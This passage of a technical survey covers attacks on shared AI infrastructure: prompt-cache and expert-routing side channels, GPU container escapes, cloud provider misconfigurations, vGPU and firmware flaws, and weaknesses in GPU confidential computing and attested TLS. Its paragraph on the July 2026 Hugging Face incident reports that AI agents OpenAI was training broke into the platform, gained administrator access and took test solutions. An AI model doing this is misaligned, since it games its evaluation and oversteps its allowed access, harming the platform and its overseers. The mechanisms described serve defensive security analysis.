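Customers' requests can also affect one another while the server is processing them. PROMPTPEEK relies on this as well as on the cache, because the order in which the scheduler runs requests reveals the match. In some mixture-of-experts models, requests in the same batch affect one another more directly.

In most mixture-of-experts models, each token selects its experts without regard to the other tokens in the batch. Under expert-choice routing, each expert instead ranks all the tokens in the batch and accepts a fixed number, so one customer's token can displace another's and change the second customer's answer. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024) describes how an attacker can use this to test guesses about a victim's prompt. The attacker fills an expert almost to its limit and checks whether their own output changes as it would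 if a guess matched the victim's text.

The researchers tested the attack on Mixtral-8x7B, a model with downloadable weights. The attack assumes that the server uses expert-choice routing and that the attacker can get requests into the victim's batch and control the rest of its contents. Mixtral normally uses token-choice routing, so the test needed a different router. Expert-choice routing is also poorly suited to chat services, because an expert would have to rank tokens that the model has not yet produced. Few customers are likely to face this attack, but giving each customer a separate cache would not stop it. The server would have to process different customers' requests in separate batches or prevent those requests from competing for experts.

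### What separation costs

The most reliable defence against cache attacks is a separate cache for each customer. vLLM supports this through a salt, an extra value that the server includes when calculating each cache entry's label. The same text then has different labels for different customers. The operator should calculate the salt from the customer's login and a secret key. When Sun and colleagues let relay customers choose a similar value themselves, two customers who chose the same one shared a cache again.

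Estimates of how much delay and expense separate caches add vary widely. Gu and colleagues expect separate caches to keep most of the benefit of caching, since different users rarely send prompts with long identical beginnings. That is less true of coding agents, which put thousands of tokens of standard instructions before every request. Yan and Zhang measured about 45% longer waits for the first token with a 14-billion-parameter model under moderate load, and waits several times as long with smaller models under heavier load. The relay study replayed 5,713 requests with agent instructions in front and calculated that full separation would make them 2.29 to 3.14 times as expensive, while sharing only the public instructions and separating everything after them would add 1.7% to 2.5%. These last figures come from a pricing model, not a running service, but they suggest that customers can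 keep their private text separate at little extra expense, provided the operator knows exactly where the public text ends.

A provider can instead keep the shared cache and delay fast answers until they look like slow ones. This still saves GPU time, but customers lose the faster response, which Yan and Zhang put at up to 73%. Their system, Mirage, delays answers only after it has seen many different continuations of the same sensitive beginning, which is common in token-by-token guessing but rare in ordinary use. It reduced the success of three published attacks to about the level of guessing and handled up to 1.6 times as many requests as separate caches. But it doesn't delay answers to the first few probes, so it would not stop an attacker who only wants to confirm one complete guess, as in the example with five. Delays are also useless if the response includes the number of cached tokens.

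Turning prefix caching off removes the signal, even within one customer's account. The provider would then have to redo the computation each time a prompt is repeated, which would have raised the wait from 69 to 120 milliseconds in the blog post's test.

### Default settings in 2026

Recent versions of vLLM turn prefix caching on by default and leave the operator to set the salt, according to *KV Cache Timing Side-Channel in Multi-Tenant LLMs*. A company that serves several customers from one copy therefore shares the cache among them unless it changes the settings.

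The large providers separate their direct customers' caches. According to Sun and colleagues in August 2026, OpenAI caches long prompts automatically and keeps each organisation's cache separate. Anthropic caches a prompt only when the customer enables caching in the request. On its own service, it separates caches by workspace, a subdivision of an organisation, but on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud it separates them only by organisation. Google's automatic cache showed no sharing between customers in any valid test.

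These boundaries separate the provider's accounts, so a company that builds a chatbot on one OpenAI account puts all its users in the same cache, much as a relay does. If the chatbot passes on response times or cached-token counts, one user could test guesses about another's prompt. Anthropic's customers can create at most 100 workspaces, which is too few to give each of a product's thousands of users a separate one. None of the five open-source relay programs in the study assigned customers separate provider accounts by default.

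### Why the weights stay hidden

A cache match depends on the text of two prompts. The weights are the same for every request, so their values do not affect which prompts match, and an attacker cannot work out the weights by trying more prompts. The KV cache does contain numbers computed with the weights, but the server never sends those numbers to customers.

Response times can reveal a model's architecture. Gu and colleagues used them to find that OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small reused a stored prefix even when the end of the prompt changed. This reuse works only if each token depends solely on the tokens before it, so the model must be a decoder-only transformer, which OpenAI had not disclosed. A separate cache for each customer would not have prevented the discovery, because it required only one account.

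Gu and colleagues cite work from 2024 that recovered the weights of the final layer of production models through commercial services, using the detailed probabilities that the services returned with their answers. The attack works without any other customer on the server, and providers can block it by returning less detail.

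## Security tests and disclosed software faults in operating GPU clouds

The security company Wiz first studied whether a shared GPU itself might expose other customers' models, prompts or datasets. Its researchers put that work aside when they saw more promising ways in through the software that NVIDIA supplies to connect containers to a GPU. An attacker would probably do the same, because a fault in the software around the GPU can expose whole files, while most timing attacks reveal only another customer's activity.

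### Escapes through NVIDIA's Container Toolkit

A container normally cannot use the host's GPU. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit gives it access by placing the driver's files inside the container as it starts. The toolkit does this on the host with root privileges, before the container's restrictions are all in force, and handles files that the customer supplied.

Wiz found a fault in how the toolkit checked those files. The toolkit listed library files in the customer's container image, confirmed that each one was inside the container, and then mounted them one by one. Mounting makes a file appear at a second location. Because the toolkit checked the whole list before the first mount, that mount could change where the next entry led after the entry had passed its check. Wiz used this to make the host's entire file system appear inside a container. The files were read-only, but they included the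 socket through which the host's Docker software accepts commands. The researchers used that socket to start a new container with full control of the machine.

This fault is CVE-2024-0132. NVIDIA's first fix, in September 2024, was incomplete, and Wiz withheld the details until version 1.17.4 completed it in early 2025. The fault also affected gVisor, Google's stricter form of container isolation, although the final step of the attack needed adjusting on some systems.

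Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a simpler escape, CVE-2025-23266. One of the toolkit's start-up programs ran on the host as root but took its environment variables from the customer's image. One such variable makes a Linux program load an extra library, so a customer could supply a library and have it run as root on the host. The malicious image was built from a three-line file. Wiz reported the fault in May 2025 at the Pwn2Own hacking contest, and NVIDIA published a fix on 15 July.

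An attacker with root access to the host can read the files and memory of every container on it, including weights and prompts, at the machine's full speed. Wiz's advice after both discoveries was never to rely on containers alone and to add at least one strong barrier, such as a VM.

If each customer's containers run in a separate VM, the escape gives the attacker root access to that VM's operating system but not to memory outside the VM. To reach that memory, the attacker also needs an unrelated fault in the hypervisor, and both faults must be present on the same host at the same time. The attack on Google's cloud in *Rain* showed that such hypervisor faults exist. Using separate VMs takes away some of the provider's flexibility, because small customers can then share a card only through vGPU or MIG.

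### What one escape opened at different providers

The consequences of the 2024 fault depended on what else was on the host. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Ben-Sasson and Riancho (2025) describe using the fault against more than ten cloud providers and compare three of them.

On Azure Container Instances, the Wiz researchers escaped from their container but reached no other customer. Replicate, which runs AI models for its users, exposed some data but noticed the intrusion. On Replicate's host, the researchers found the password to a central database holding the request queue for every model on the platform, public and private. According to *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben-Sasson and Riancho, 2025), someone with that password could have read or interfered with customers' prompts and the models' answers.

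DigitalOcean's Paperspace service fared worst. The host held credentials for Kubernetes, the software that assigns containers to machines. These credentials worked across a cluster of more than 700 machines and gave access to other customers' models, source code and secrets. This is the clearest public demonstration that an ordinary customer of a commercial GPU service could have taken another customer's weights.

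At Replicate and DigitalOcean, a credential on the host gave the researchers access to a system that all customers shared, so they did not need to read another customer's memory. Running each container in its own VM would not have prevented this if the VM had held the same credential. A provider also has to keep such credentials off any machine that runs customers' code, or restrict each one to a single customer's data.

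Wiz worked with NVIDIA, Replicate and DigitalOcean on the fixes. Replicate's and DigitalOcean's own changes have no published dates. In 2024, Wiz had also found ways into Hugging Face, where developers store and share models, and SAP AI Core, and both companies fixed the problems before Wiz published them.

Microsoft's *Coordinated disclosure of vulnerability in Azure Container Instances Service* (2021) reported an earlier Azure fault, found by Palo Alto Networks, that could have let one customer see others' information. Microsoft found no sign of misuse and notified the customers whose containers ran on the same clusters as the researchers'. That experience may have helped the service withstand the later attack.

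### Tests of 25 GPU clouds

The research firm SemiAnalysis rates companies that rent out GPUs. Many of these companies are "neoclouds", newer providers that specialise in GPU rental. SemiAnalysis examined 32 clusters from 25 providers between April and July 2026. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes the findings.

The testers worked from customer accounts that the providers gave them. They compared the installed software with the oldest versions free of known flaws, and checked which of other customers' machines and records they could see. They also interviewed providers and their customers about how each service was designed. When something looked wrong, they sometimes built a working attack. In the most serious case, they obtained a second account from the provider so that they could attack it instead of another customer's. They discovered no new flaws.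 Every weakness they used was either already public or a mistake in how the provider set up its systems.

At one provider, each customer had a monitoring dashboard that displayed only their own machines, but the dashboard fetched its data with a key that could read every customer's. The testers used the key directly and received logs and measurements for all customers, including banks, telecoms companies, AI research institutions and a national intelligence agency. The data covered GPU and NVLink activity, storage use, project names, and the number of requests to language models and how quickly they began to answer. It did not include prompts or weights. *NVBleed* needed hardware counters to observe a neighbour's NVLink traffic, whereas a customer here could look up that activity with the key. The provider fixed the fault within a week.

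The networks between servers had faults too. InfiniBand, a fast network that connects GPU servers, separates customers with partition keys, so that a machine can see only those in its own partitions. One provider had created a new partition but left the default one active. A standard diagnostic tool then listed 532 machines and endpoints, some with names that identified other customers, and the testers did not probe further. On another cluster, the testers' machines belonged both to their own partition and to the default one, which covered the whole network. The testers could find 80 machines but could not get their own four to reach one another. The provider of that cluster also had a key that gave root access to every machine in it without a password, so an attacker would have needed to steal only that key to control them all.

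The most serious failure was in cluster management. One provider put several customers' containers on the same machines and used vCluster, a program that gives each customer what looks like a separate Kubernetes cluster. The installed software was at least two years out of date. The program that starts containers on each machine was reachable from the public internet, and the provider did not properly enforce the default block on traffic between customers. The testers saw three possible attacks, built one in an afternoon, and used it to run commands in their second account. In response, vCluster's *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026) states that the provider had gone against vCluster's documentation, as the testers also concluded.

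One of the other customers on those machines was a well-known company that serves open-weight models through OpenRouter. Nanos and colleagues say the data they could read included data from such inference services, and warn that an attacker might also change the models' answers. An attacker who controlled those answers could take over the computers of people who let coding agents using the model run commands without approval, even if those people had never rented a GPU. The provider fixed the problem only after a few months of reminders.

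The testers also used NVIDIAScape to escape from containers on several providers' machines, about a year after NVIDIA had fixed the flaw. They gained root access to the surrounding VM and went no further. The article also lists breakouts from VMs, but the escapes it explains ended at the VM. Its other findings include storage servers that did not enforce access rules and management networks open to customers, both of which exposed information about other tenants.

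Every provider confirmed a repair in writing or passed a retest within the testers' 90-day deadline. The article does not name the providers that exposed their customers, so tenants cannot find out whether theirs was one of them. It does name Azure, but for running an NVIDIA driver older than the recommended minimum.

The sample cannot show how common these faults are. The title refers to "most" neoclouds, but the article never states how many of the 25 failed each test. The providers had supplied clusters for a public rating, which probably attracts the more confident ones. But one provider blamed a missing security key on the rush to hand over the machines, so some test clusters may have been less secure than those of paying customers. SemiAnalysis also sells research about this industry. Still, the exposed customers included sensitive organisations, and the testers needed only an account,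 public descriptions of old flaws and some help from AI models to find the faults.

The leading AI developers are less exposed because, according to Nanos and colleagues, they rent whole machines and generally give the provider at most read-only access to their systems.

### Faults in the software that divides a GPU between VMs

Wiz recommends VMs as the barrier, but VMs that share a card through vGPU all depend on one manager program in the hypervisor, and NVIDIA keeps finding faults in it. The vulnerability database GCVE (2025) records one from the summer of 2025 that let a malicious VM write past the end of a buffer in the manager and possibly run its own code there. NVD's *CVE-2025-33220 Detail* describes another, published in January 2026, that let a VM make the manager use memory it had already released. Tenable's *NVIDIA Virtual GPU Manager Multiple Vulnerabilities (May 2026)* (2026)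 lists several more.

The largest batch came on 30 September 2026, when NVIDIA disclosed 114 flaws in its drivers and vGPU software (Security NEXT, *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性*, 2026). Sixteen were in the vGPU software (HardverFokusz.hu, *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz*, 2026). The worst of these, in the Linux version of the vGPU manager, scored 9.9 out of 10 for severity.

An attacker who ran code in the manager could presumably read the GPU memory of every VM on the card. But these notices give NVIDIA's judgement of what "might" happen, and nobody has publicly demonstrated a tenant reading a neighbour's data this way. GCVE listed no known exploitation of the 2025 fault when it was new. The evidence is therefore weaker than for the KVM fault of November 2026, which researchers at Terra Security used to read a host's memory from inside a VM. Still, new faults keep appearing,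 which suggests that more remain. Passthrough tenants avoid these faults because their VMs do not use the manager.

Two of the flaws relate to earlier experiments. One allowed a VM to read GPU measurements that other VMs' work could influence (GCVE, 2025). NVIDIA treated this as a vulnerability, although it had decided a few months earlier that the translation-buffer attack, which also reveals a neighbour's activity, was not a bug. The difference is probably that software supplied these measurements directly, so an update could stop them from being exposed. The other flaw, in the management of MIG partitions, could corrupt data or hang the card when someone changed the partitions, but Tenable does not mention any disclosure of data.

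### Memory that the GPU did not clear

A GPU can also leak data without any escape if it doesn't clear its memory between programs. Sorensen and Khlaaf, of the security company Trail of Bits, reported this flaw in January 2024 and named it *LeftoverLocals*. GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm, and some from Imagination Technologies, did not clear local memory, a small, fast scratch space inside each compute unit, when they switched programs. To see the old values, an attacker only had to run a program that read its local memory before writing to it.

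On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a desktop card, about 5.5 megabytes leaked each time the GPU ran a piece of work, or about 181 megabytes over a single question to a language model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers searched this data for the inputs to the model's last layer. They then computed that layer's output using a downloaded copy of the model and recovered the answer with high precision.

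Unlike nearly all of the timing attacks, this attack recovered contents, but it crossed only the boundary between processes. The attacker also needed the model's weights in advance, so the attack could expose a user's answers but not steal the model. The researchers found no such leak on GPUs from NVIDIA, Intel or Arm, so most GPUs that companies rented for AI were unaffected. Apple and Qualcomm fixed some of their devices, Imagination released a fix, and AMD announced an optional mode that clears the memory.

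### Firmware that outlasts a tenant

A tenant who rents a whole server doesn't share it with other tenants but may still be at risk from the previous one. Providers normally reinstall the operating system between customers. This replaces what is on the disk, but not what is stored in the several smaller computers inside the server, which have their own storage.

One fault involves NVIDIA's BlueField network cards, which have their own processors, memory and copy of Linux. Providers use them to keep customers' networks apart. By default, the server's administrator can connect to the card's processors and install new software on them. Nanos and colleagues point out that a tenant who rents the whole server is usually its administrator. Such a tenant could replace the software meant to confine them, and the replacement would still be there for the next customer. It could then read any weights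 that the server fetched over the network without encryption. The testers checked only a handful of providers for this fault and found the connection open on at least one machine, but they do not report installing anything. A stricter setting on the card blocks the connection, and providers can also reinstall the card's software after each rental.

Another is the baseboard management controller, a chip on the motherboard that lets the provider restart and monitor the server remotely. NVIDIA warns that an attacker who takes over this controller can stay in the system in ways that are sometimes impossible to detect. *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware* describes flaws in the controllers on Supermicro motherboards that let malicious firmware become permanent. One of these flaws resulted from an incomplete fix for an earlier flaw that NVIDIA had discovered.

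Eclypsium, a company that sells firmware security, tested the problem on IBM's commercial cloud in 2019. Its researchers rented a server, changed one bit in the controller's firmware, returned the server and then rented it again. The change was still there. After this work, known as Cloudborne, IBM said it would rewrite the controller's firmware between customers.

Eclypsium's later work with NVIDIA concerns what an attacker could do with such access. Garland (2026), in *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*, announced a demonstration in October of how a compromise of AI infrastructure could affect a model and its reasoning without traditional security tools detecting it. The harm is tampering, which an owner who worried only about copied weights would miss. But the demonstration starts from a compromised system, so it gives little evidence of how often a tenant could leave one behind for the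 next customer. That depends on whether each provider rewrites the firmware.

### The record of actual theft

There is no publicly documented case of someone stealing model weights by sharing hardware with the owner. The nearest incident is a break-in disclosed on 6 December 2026 by NHN Cloud, which runs South Korea's National AI Data Center. According to KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* (2026), an attacker used a flaw in an NVIDIA driver to reach a container, and malicious code was later found on some hypervisors. Some customers' virtual servers had communicated with outside addresses.

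These attackers were not researchers, and they appear to have crossed the boundaries between tenants. NHN Cloud has not identified the driver flaw, and it is unclear whether the attackers were customers or outsiders. The company has not confirmed that any personal data left its systems, although ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud's Hypervisor* (2026) reports that it is sending affected customers separate notices about data leaks. Neither account mentions model weights.

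In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training broke into Hugging Face, a shared AI platform, and stole data, though not model weights. They got in by uploading files to its dataset service, as any user can. According to Nanos and colleagues, the files made the service reveal credentials and then run the agents' code, and within about two days the agents had administrator access to several clusters. OpenAI said the agents were after the solutions to a test, which they took from Hugging Face's production database.

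The lack of documented weight theft would be reassuring only if thefts usually became public. Suppose someone puts the chance that at least one has happened at 20%, and assumes that a theft would come to light one time in ten. Hearing of none should lower their estimate only to

0.2 × 0.9 ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 18%

If nine in ten thefts were discovered, the estimate would fall to about 2%. These figures are illustrative, but several things suggest that the true discovery rate is low. Copying weights leaves the original in place, so the owner would not notice anything missing. Amazon's and Google's monitoring detected none of the *Rain* attacks in months of testing, and a provider with software two years out of date is unlikely to do better. Laws on reporting breaches mostly concern personal data, so a company whose weights leak may not have to tell the public.

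Providers also have commercial reasons not to disclose security problems. In November 2025, testers were able to see InfiniBand endpoints at one provider. Its marketing department twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or soften the sentence about them because it might harm the brand, but SemiAnalysis kept the finding.

Break-ins through software are easier to notice than side-channel attacks. Replicate noticed the Wiz researchers, and Hugging Face detected the agents four days after they started. The lack of reports is therefore slightly stronger evidence against large-scale escapes than against slow attacks that only read memory. Thefts between tenants may also be rare because there are easier ways to get weights. The best-known leaks, of Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024, began with copies that the developers had given to others.

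## Audits and benchmarks of confidential computing on GPUs

Several of the attacks described so far let researchers read the host's memory, which the operator of an ordinary cloud can do at any time.

With confidential computing, a tenant no longer has to trust the hypervisor, the host's operating system or the provider's staff. The tenant instead trusts the makers of the CPU and GPU, along with the software in its own VM. The provider still controls the machine and can switch the VM off, but the hardware should stop the provider from reading the VM's memory or changing it without detection. The same protection should apply against another tenant who takes over the hypervisor.

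### From an encrypted VM to decrypted weights

According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), NVIDIA's GPUs can provide confidential computing only in a server whose CPU supports Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) or AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV). On AMD CPUs, NVIDIA recommends SEV-SNP, the newer form of SEV, which also guards against tampering with memory.

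The most detailed public account of what happens next is an audit of the H100 by IBM Research and Ohio State University, which Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, describe. A model reaches the GPU in six steps:

1. **The VM starts.** The CPU creates a key for this VM alone, and a circuit in its memory controller encrypts whatever the VM writes to its private memory. The hypervisor still decides which memory the VM gets and when it runs, but it sees only encrypted data.
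2. **The GPU starts.** The GPU contains several small processors, and each one's software must carry a valid NVIDIA signature before it can run. The GPU then blocks the host from most of its control registers and most of its memory.
3. **The VM and GPU agree on keys.** NVIDIA's driver, inside the VM, and a processor on the GPU set up a shared secret that the host does not know. From it they derive 44 keys for different kinds and directions of traffic.
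4. **The GPU proves what it is.** NVIDIA burns a unique key into every GPU during manufacture. Using a second key that depends on the first, the GPU signs a report containing 64 measurements of its firmware and settings. A program in the VM checks the signature, asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of the certificates, and compares the measurements with NVIDIA's reference values.
5. **The owner releases the weights.** Until now the weights have been on a disk, encrypted with a key that the owner keeps elsewhere. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, from July 2026, describes a service that checks the GPU's report together with one from the CPU. If both are in order, the owner can send the decryption key to the VM.
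6. **The weights move to the GPU.** The GPU cannot read the VM's private memory. The VM therefore encrypts the weights with one of the shared keys and puts them in a bounce buffer, an area of main memory open to both sides and to the host. The GPU copies them from there, checks that nobody has changed them, and decrypts them into its protected memory. A counter advances with each transfer, so the GPU rejects old data that the host tries to send again.

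Prompts follow the same route as the weights, and answers return along it in reverse. The checks in steps 4 and 5 normally happen once, when the service starts, so they don't slow down individual requests.

Attestation, the checking of these signed reports, establishes which software started on genuine hardware, and not whether that software is safe.

### What Hopper and Blackwell encrypt

Published accounts disagree about whether GPU memory is encrypted. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025), a study from ETH Zurich, states that the H100 leaves its memory unencrypted and that its Blackwell successor, the B100, encrypts it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) also states that weights stay encrypted in the memory of a B200. But *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) states that both generations store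 weights in memory unencrypted and only restrict who can read that memory.

NVIDIA's documents fit the last account better. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe GPUs of both generations decrypting data on its way into their internal protected storage. In its July 2026 article, NVIDIA says that Blackwell encrypts NVLink but does not mention encrypted memory. The two papers that describe Blackwell's memory as encrypted did not test whether it is. Chrapek and colleagues could not find a cloud that rented out a B100 with confidential computing, and Asad and Grunseid measured only speed. Unless NVIDIA documents otherwise, tenants should assume that their weights are unencrypted in GPU memory on both generations and protected by access controls.

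Blackwell encrypts NVLink in hardware, for up to eight GPUs, but Hopper does not encrypt it. At first, a confidential VM could use only one Hopper GPU. NVIDIA later added Protected PCIe, a mode that gives one VM all eight GPUs and all four NVLink switches in an H100 or H200 server. NVIDIA left NVLink unencrypted in this mode to improve performance. No other tenant has a GPU on those links, but somebody who could tap them would see the traffic. Jain and colleagues incorrectly describe NVLink as encrypted on both generations.

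| Where the data is | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| VM's private main memory | Encrypted by the CPU | Encrypted by the CPU |
| PCIe link | Encrypted, through bounce buffers | Encrypted, through bounce buffers |
| GPU memory | Plain, with restricted access | Probably plain, with restricted access |
| NVLink | Plain | Encrypted |

Blackwell GPUs should eventually stop needing bounce buffers. Under a newer standard, a GPU that has passed its checks can read the VM's private memory directly over an encrypted PCIe link. The CPU, the GPU and any switch between them must all support the standard. Asad and Grunseid report that the hardware and driver support was not yet shipping for their system in June 2026.

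### The IBM and Ohio State audit

NVIDIA publishes few details of how these protections work, and much of the software is closed. Gu and colleagues studied a single H100 assigned to a VM with SEV-SNP. They modified the open parts of the driver, intercepted calls from the closed parts, and compared what they saw with NVIDIA's patents. From this they reconstructed the functions of the GPU's internal processors, the start-up sequence, the list of keys, and six routes that data takes between the VM and the GPU.

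Gu and colleagues also tested the barrier around the control registers with a program that read all 4.2 million positions where the host might find a register. With confidential computing off, 7.94% of the positions returned a nonzero value. With it on, only 1,042 did, or about 0.02%. NVIDIA does not document what those 1,042 are for, and Gu and colleagues asked the company to explain why the host needs them.

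The audit found no route on which weights or prompts crossed in plain form, but every route it could inspect gave the host some information:

| Route | What it carries | What the host can see or change |
|---|---|---|
| Driver commands | Instructions for the GPU's control processor | Queue headers are readable, and the host can reorder, repeat or drop commands |
| Driver memory transfers | Small blocks of data | Timing separates 4,096-byte transfers from those of 256 bytes or less |
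| Memory faults | Reports of failed memory accesses | The host can see when a new report arrives |
| Unified memory | Pages that move between main and GPU memory | Some queue pointers and completion signals have no protection |
| Memory clearing | Commands to erase freed memory | The host can read the commands and alter the signal that they have finished |
| CUDA | Weights, prompts and program code | Unknown, because the software is closed |

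The host can easily find the command queue by searching memory for a page whose first entry points to itself, because the queue's address list begins with the list's own address. The contents of each command are encrypted, but reordering the commands could interfere with a computation. Gu and colleagues reported all these weaknesses to NVIDIA and did not turn any of them into an attack that recovered data.

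The last row matters most to a model's owner because it covers the route the weights take. The auditors saw the CUDA software collect encryption keys but could only infer how it used them. Asad and Grunseid's benchmark gives some evidence of that use. While copying 8.25 gibibytes from a B200 to its VM, they counted 17,505 decryption calls covering 8.44 gibibytes, so the software was evidently encrypting bulk data in that direction. The count cannot show whether the encryption is free of mistakes.

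The auditors' threat model, the list of attackers the design is supposed to resist, includes an attacker who controls the host, can tap the PCIe link and may try to install different firmware on the GPU. It excludes attacks that only stop the service and sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe its memory. It also assumes that the VM itself is secure, because anyone who breaks into the VM can use the GPU as the VM's owner does.

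### What encryption leaves visible

Encryption hides the contents of a VM's memory, but the host still manages that memory and can observe how the VM uses it. *SparSEEty* (2026) describes how this works under TDX. The host has the CPU's security software block a page. When the VM next tries to access that page, the CPU reports a fault, which shows the host which page it was. By repeatedly blocking and unblocking pages, the host can record the order in which the VM accesses them. It can also detect when the VM first uses new memory.

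Such a record can be enough to recover the text of a prompt. A language model's tokenizer splits a prompt into tokens by looking up pieces of it in a table, so the addresses it reads depend on what the user wrote. *OTRO* (2026) describes an attack on this process called TDXRay. The host first sends its own prompts to learn where each table entry is. It then combines page blocking with a cache side channel, which narrows each access to a 64-byte block. From the sequence of accesses, it reconstructs other users' prompts. The reconstructions were more than 90% similar to the originals across several families of models, even though the VM's memory stayed encrypted.

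Like other attacks that rely on memory access patterns, TDXRay exposes model weights much less than prompts, so it mainly concerns companies that use confidential computing to hide their customers' prompts.

Gu and colleagues list several more attacks on Intel's and AMD's designs. TDXdown (2024) and TDXploit (2025) interrupt a TDX VM after each instruction, which makes its behaviour much easier to observe. CounterSEVeillance (2025) attacks SEV-SNP and TELESCOPE (2026) attacks TDX, both using the processor's performance counters. Intel and AMD can fix many such flaws through firmware updates, so an owner should check the firmware version in the CPU's report before releasing a key. These attacks require control of the host, unlike VMScape, which a tenant can run from an ordinary VM.

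On the GPU, NVIDIA's confidential mode removes some of the tools that earlier attackers used. Asad and Grunseid found that it disables GPU profiling and makes CUDA's event timers unreliable, both by design, to prevent side channels. At least one other clock on the GPU still works, and they used it to time their own tests.

### Tapping the memory modules

Three attacks published in the autumn of 2025 required an interposer as well as control of the host's software. An interposer is a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its socket and can record or redirect the signals.

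Battering RAM attacked DDR4, the older type of server memory, with a board that cost about $50. The board behaves normally while the server starts and checks its memory, then redirects some addresses, which lets the attacker copy or replace encrypted data. The attack worked against SEV-SNP and against SGX, Intel's older technology for protecting single programs. WireTap recorded DDR4 traffic and extracted the key that an Intel processor uses to sign SGX reports. TEE.fail used equipment that cost less than $1,000 to extend this approach to DDR5, and so to current servers with TDX and SEV-SNP.

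WireTap and TEE.fail exploit the way these CPUs encrypt memory. To save time and space, the CPUs always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same value. An observer can therefore see when a value repeats, and can work out a secret signing key by watching the CPU compute a signature with it. With that key, the attacker can sign a report for a VM that has no protection. TEE.fail also used forged reports to undermine NVIDIA's confidential computing, which relies on the CPU to protect the VM that controls the GPU.

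A tenant could not do this from a rented VM, because it requires opening the server, installing the board and controlling the host's software. The provider's technicians, a supplier or an intruder could do it, and they are among the people confidential computing is supposed to guard against. A stolen signing key can also be used far from the server it came from. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that the organisation running a data centre should vouch for each of its machines, so that a valid report from an unknown machine would not be enough. Tenants would then have to trust the operator to keep attackers away from its hardware, but they would not have to trust it to leave their data alone.

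Intel and AMD replied that their products don't promise to prevent physical attacks like these. Neither TEE.fail nor WireTap has an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The vendors' position is hard to reconcile with the threat model described by IBM and Ohio State, which includes attackers with physical access who can read main memory. Confidential computing may therefore not protect tenants from a technician on the provider's staff with an interposer.

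### Attested connections that reach the wrong machine

A signed attestation report is useful only if it comes from the machine at the other end of the connection. Web browsers and servers normally use Transport Layer Security (TLS), in which a server proves its identity with a certificate. In attested TLS, the server sends an attestation report while setting up the connection.

In *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) analysed Intel's version and a draft internet standard. Both replaced the check of the server's identity with a check of its software. A client could therefore confirm that it had reached the right program on genuine hardware, but not whose hardware it was. An attacker who can redirect traffic can send the client to any other machine that runs the same program. This is harmless if that machine is secure, but an attacker who has broken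 into it can read everything the client sends. The machine can be anywhere, and could be the attacker's own with an interposer attached.

A model's owner is most at risk when the decryption key is released, because an attacker who receives it and already has the encrypted file gets the whole model.

A related attack, called a relay, works even if the client checks the server's identity. The attacker connects to the real server, obtains its genuine report and presents it on a separate connection with the client. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) models seven ways of tying a report to a connection in ProVerif, a program that searches security protocols for attacks. None tied the report to the keys that encrypt the client's data. One resulting vulnerability, CVE-2026-33697, scored 7.5 out of 10 for severity.

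The relay requires the attacker to obtain a temporary private key from inside the encrypted VM, which is difficult. *TEE Anchor* argues that this takes a physical attack if the VM's software is sound. Sardar and colleagues disagree, suggesting that weak random numbers could also reveal the key. They cite a fault in AMD's Zen 5 processors, which could return insufficiently random values while indicating success, but they do not show that it exposed a key in any real service. The score of 7.5 is higher than those of most attacks on confidential hardware, partly because of the decision not to score the interposer attacks.

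Vendors have mostly accepted the findings. Cocos AI and Edgeless Systems, which make software for confidential computing, published security notices in 2026, and Privasys moved to a different method in September. That month, Sardar and colleagues judged that Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's AI service were still vulnerable. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) identifies the Meta service as Private Processing, which handles AI requests from WhatsApp. Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* accepts that the flaw is real but objects to headlines declaring confidential computing broken, because the fault is in one way of combining attestation with a connection. Anjuna sells a product that it says already avoids the problem, but the distinction is fair.

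Sardar and colleagues recommend fixing this by setting up the connection first and carrying out attestation inside it. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose another fix in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*. The CPU's report covers the server's temporary key for each connection, and no data leaves the client's side until the check succeeds. Checking an ordinary certificate as well as the report would prevent the simpler diversion, unless the attacker has the certificate's key.

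### Scrambling the weights in GPU memory

Encrypted links don't protect against an attacker who can read GPU memory directly. CloakLM, developed by Jain and colleagues at Georgia Tech, tries to make anything copied this way useless. It is a change of about 300 lines to PyTorch and vLLM, and it works with or without confidential computing.

These programs normally load a model's layers in order and put each one in an unbroken stretch of memory, so a thief can easily tell where each layer begins. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters each one across 2-megabyte pages, which it can move from time to time. The model still runs normally because the GPU's page tables record where each page is. CloakLM also fills idle time on the PCIe link with dummy transfers to slow down anyone copying memory across it.

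Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM on NVIDIA's L40S, a server card. They gave the attacker a copy of GPU memory, the model's design and one correct pair of input and output. The attacker tried different orders of the model's pieces until the model gave the right output. The attacker rebuilt up to 11 gigabytes of a Llama model in about eight hours without CloakLM, but could not rebuild even 64 megabytes in the same time with it. Shuffling took between 1.6 and 3 seconds, and the researchers measured no slowdown in the model's answers.

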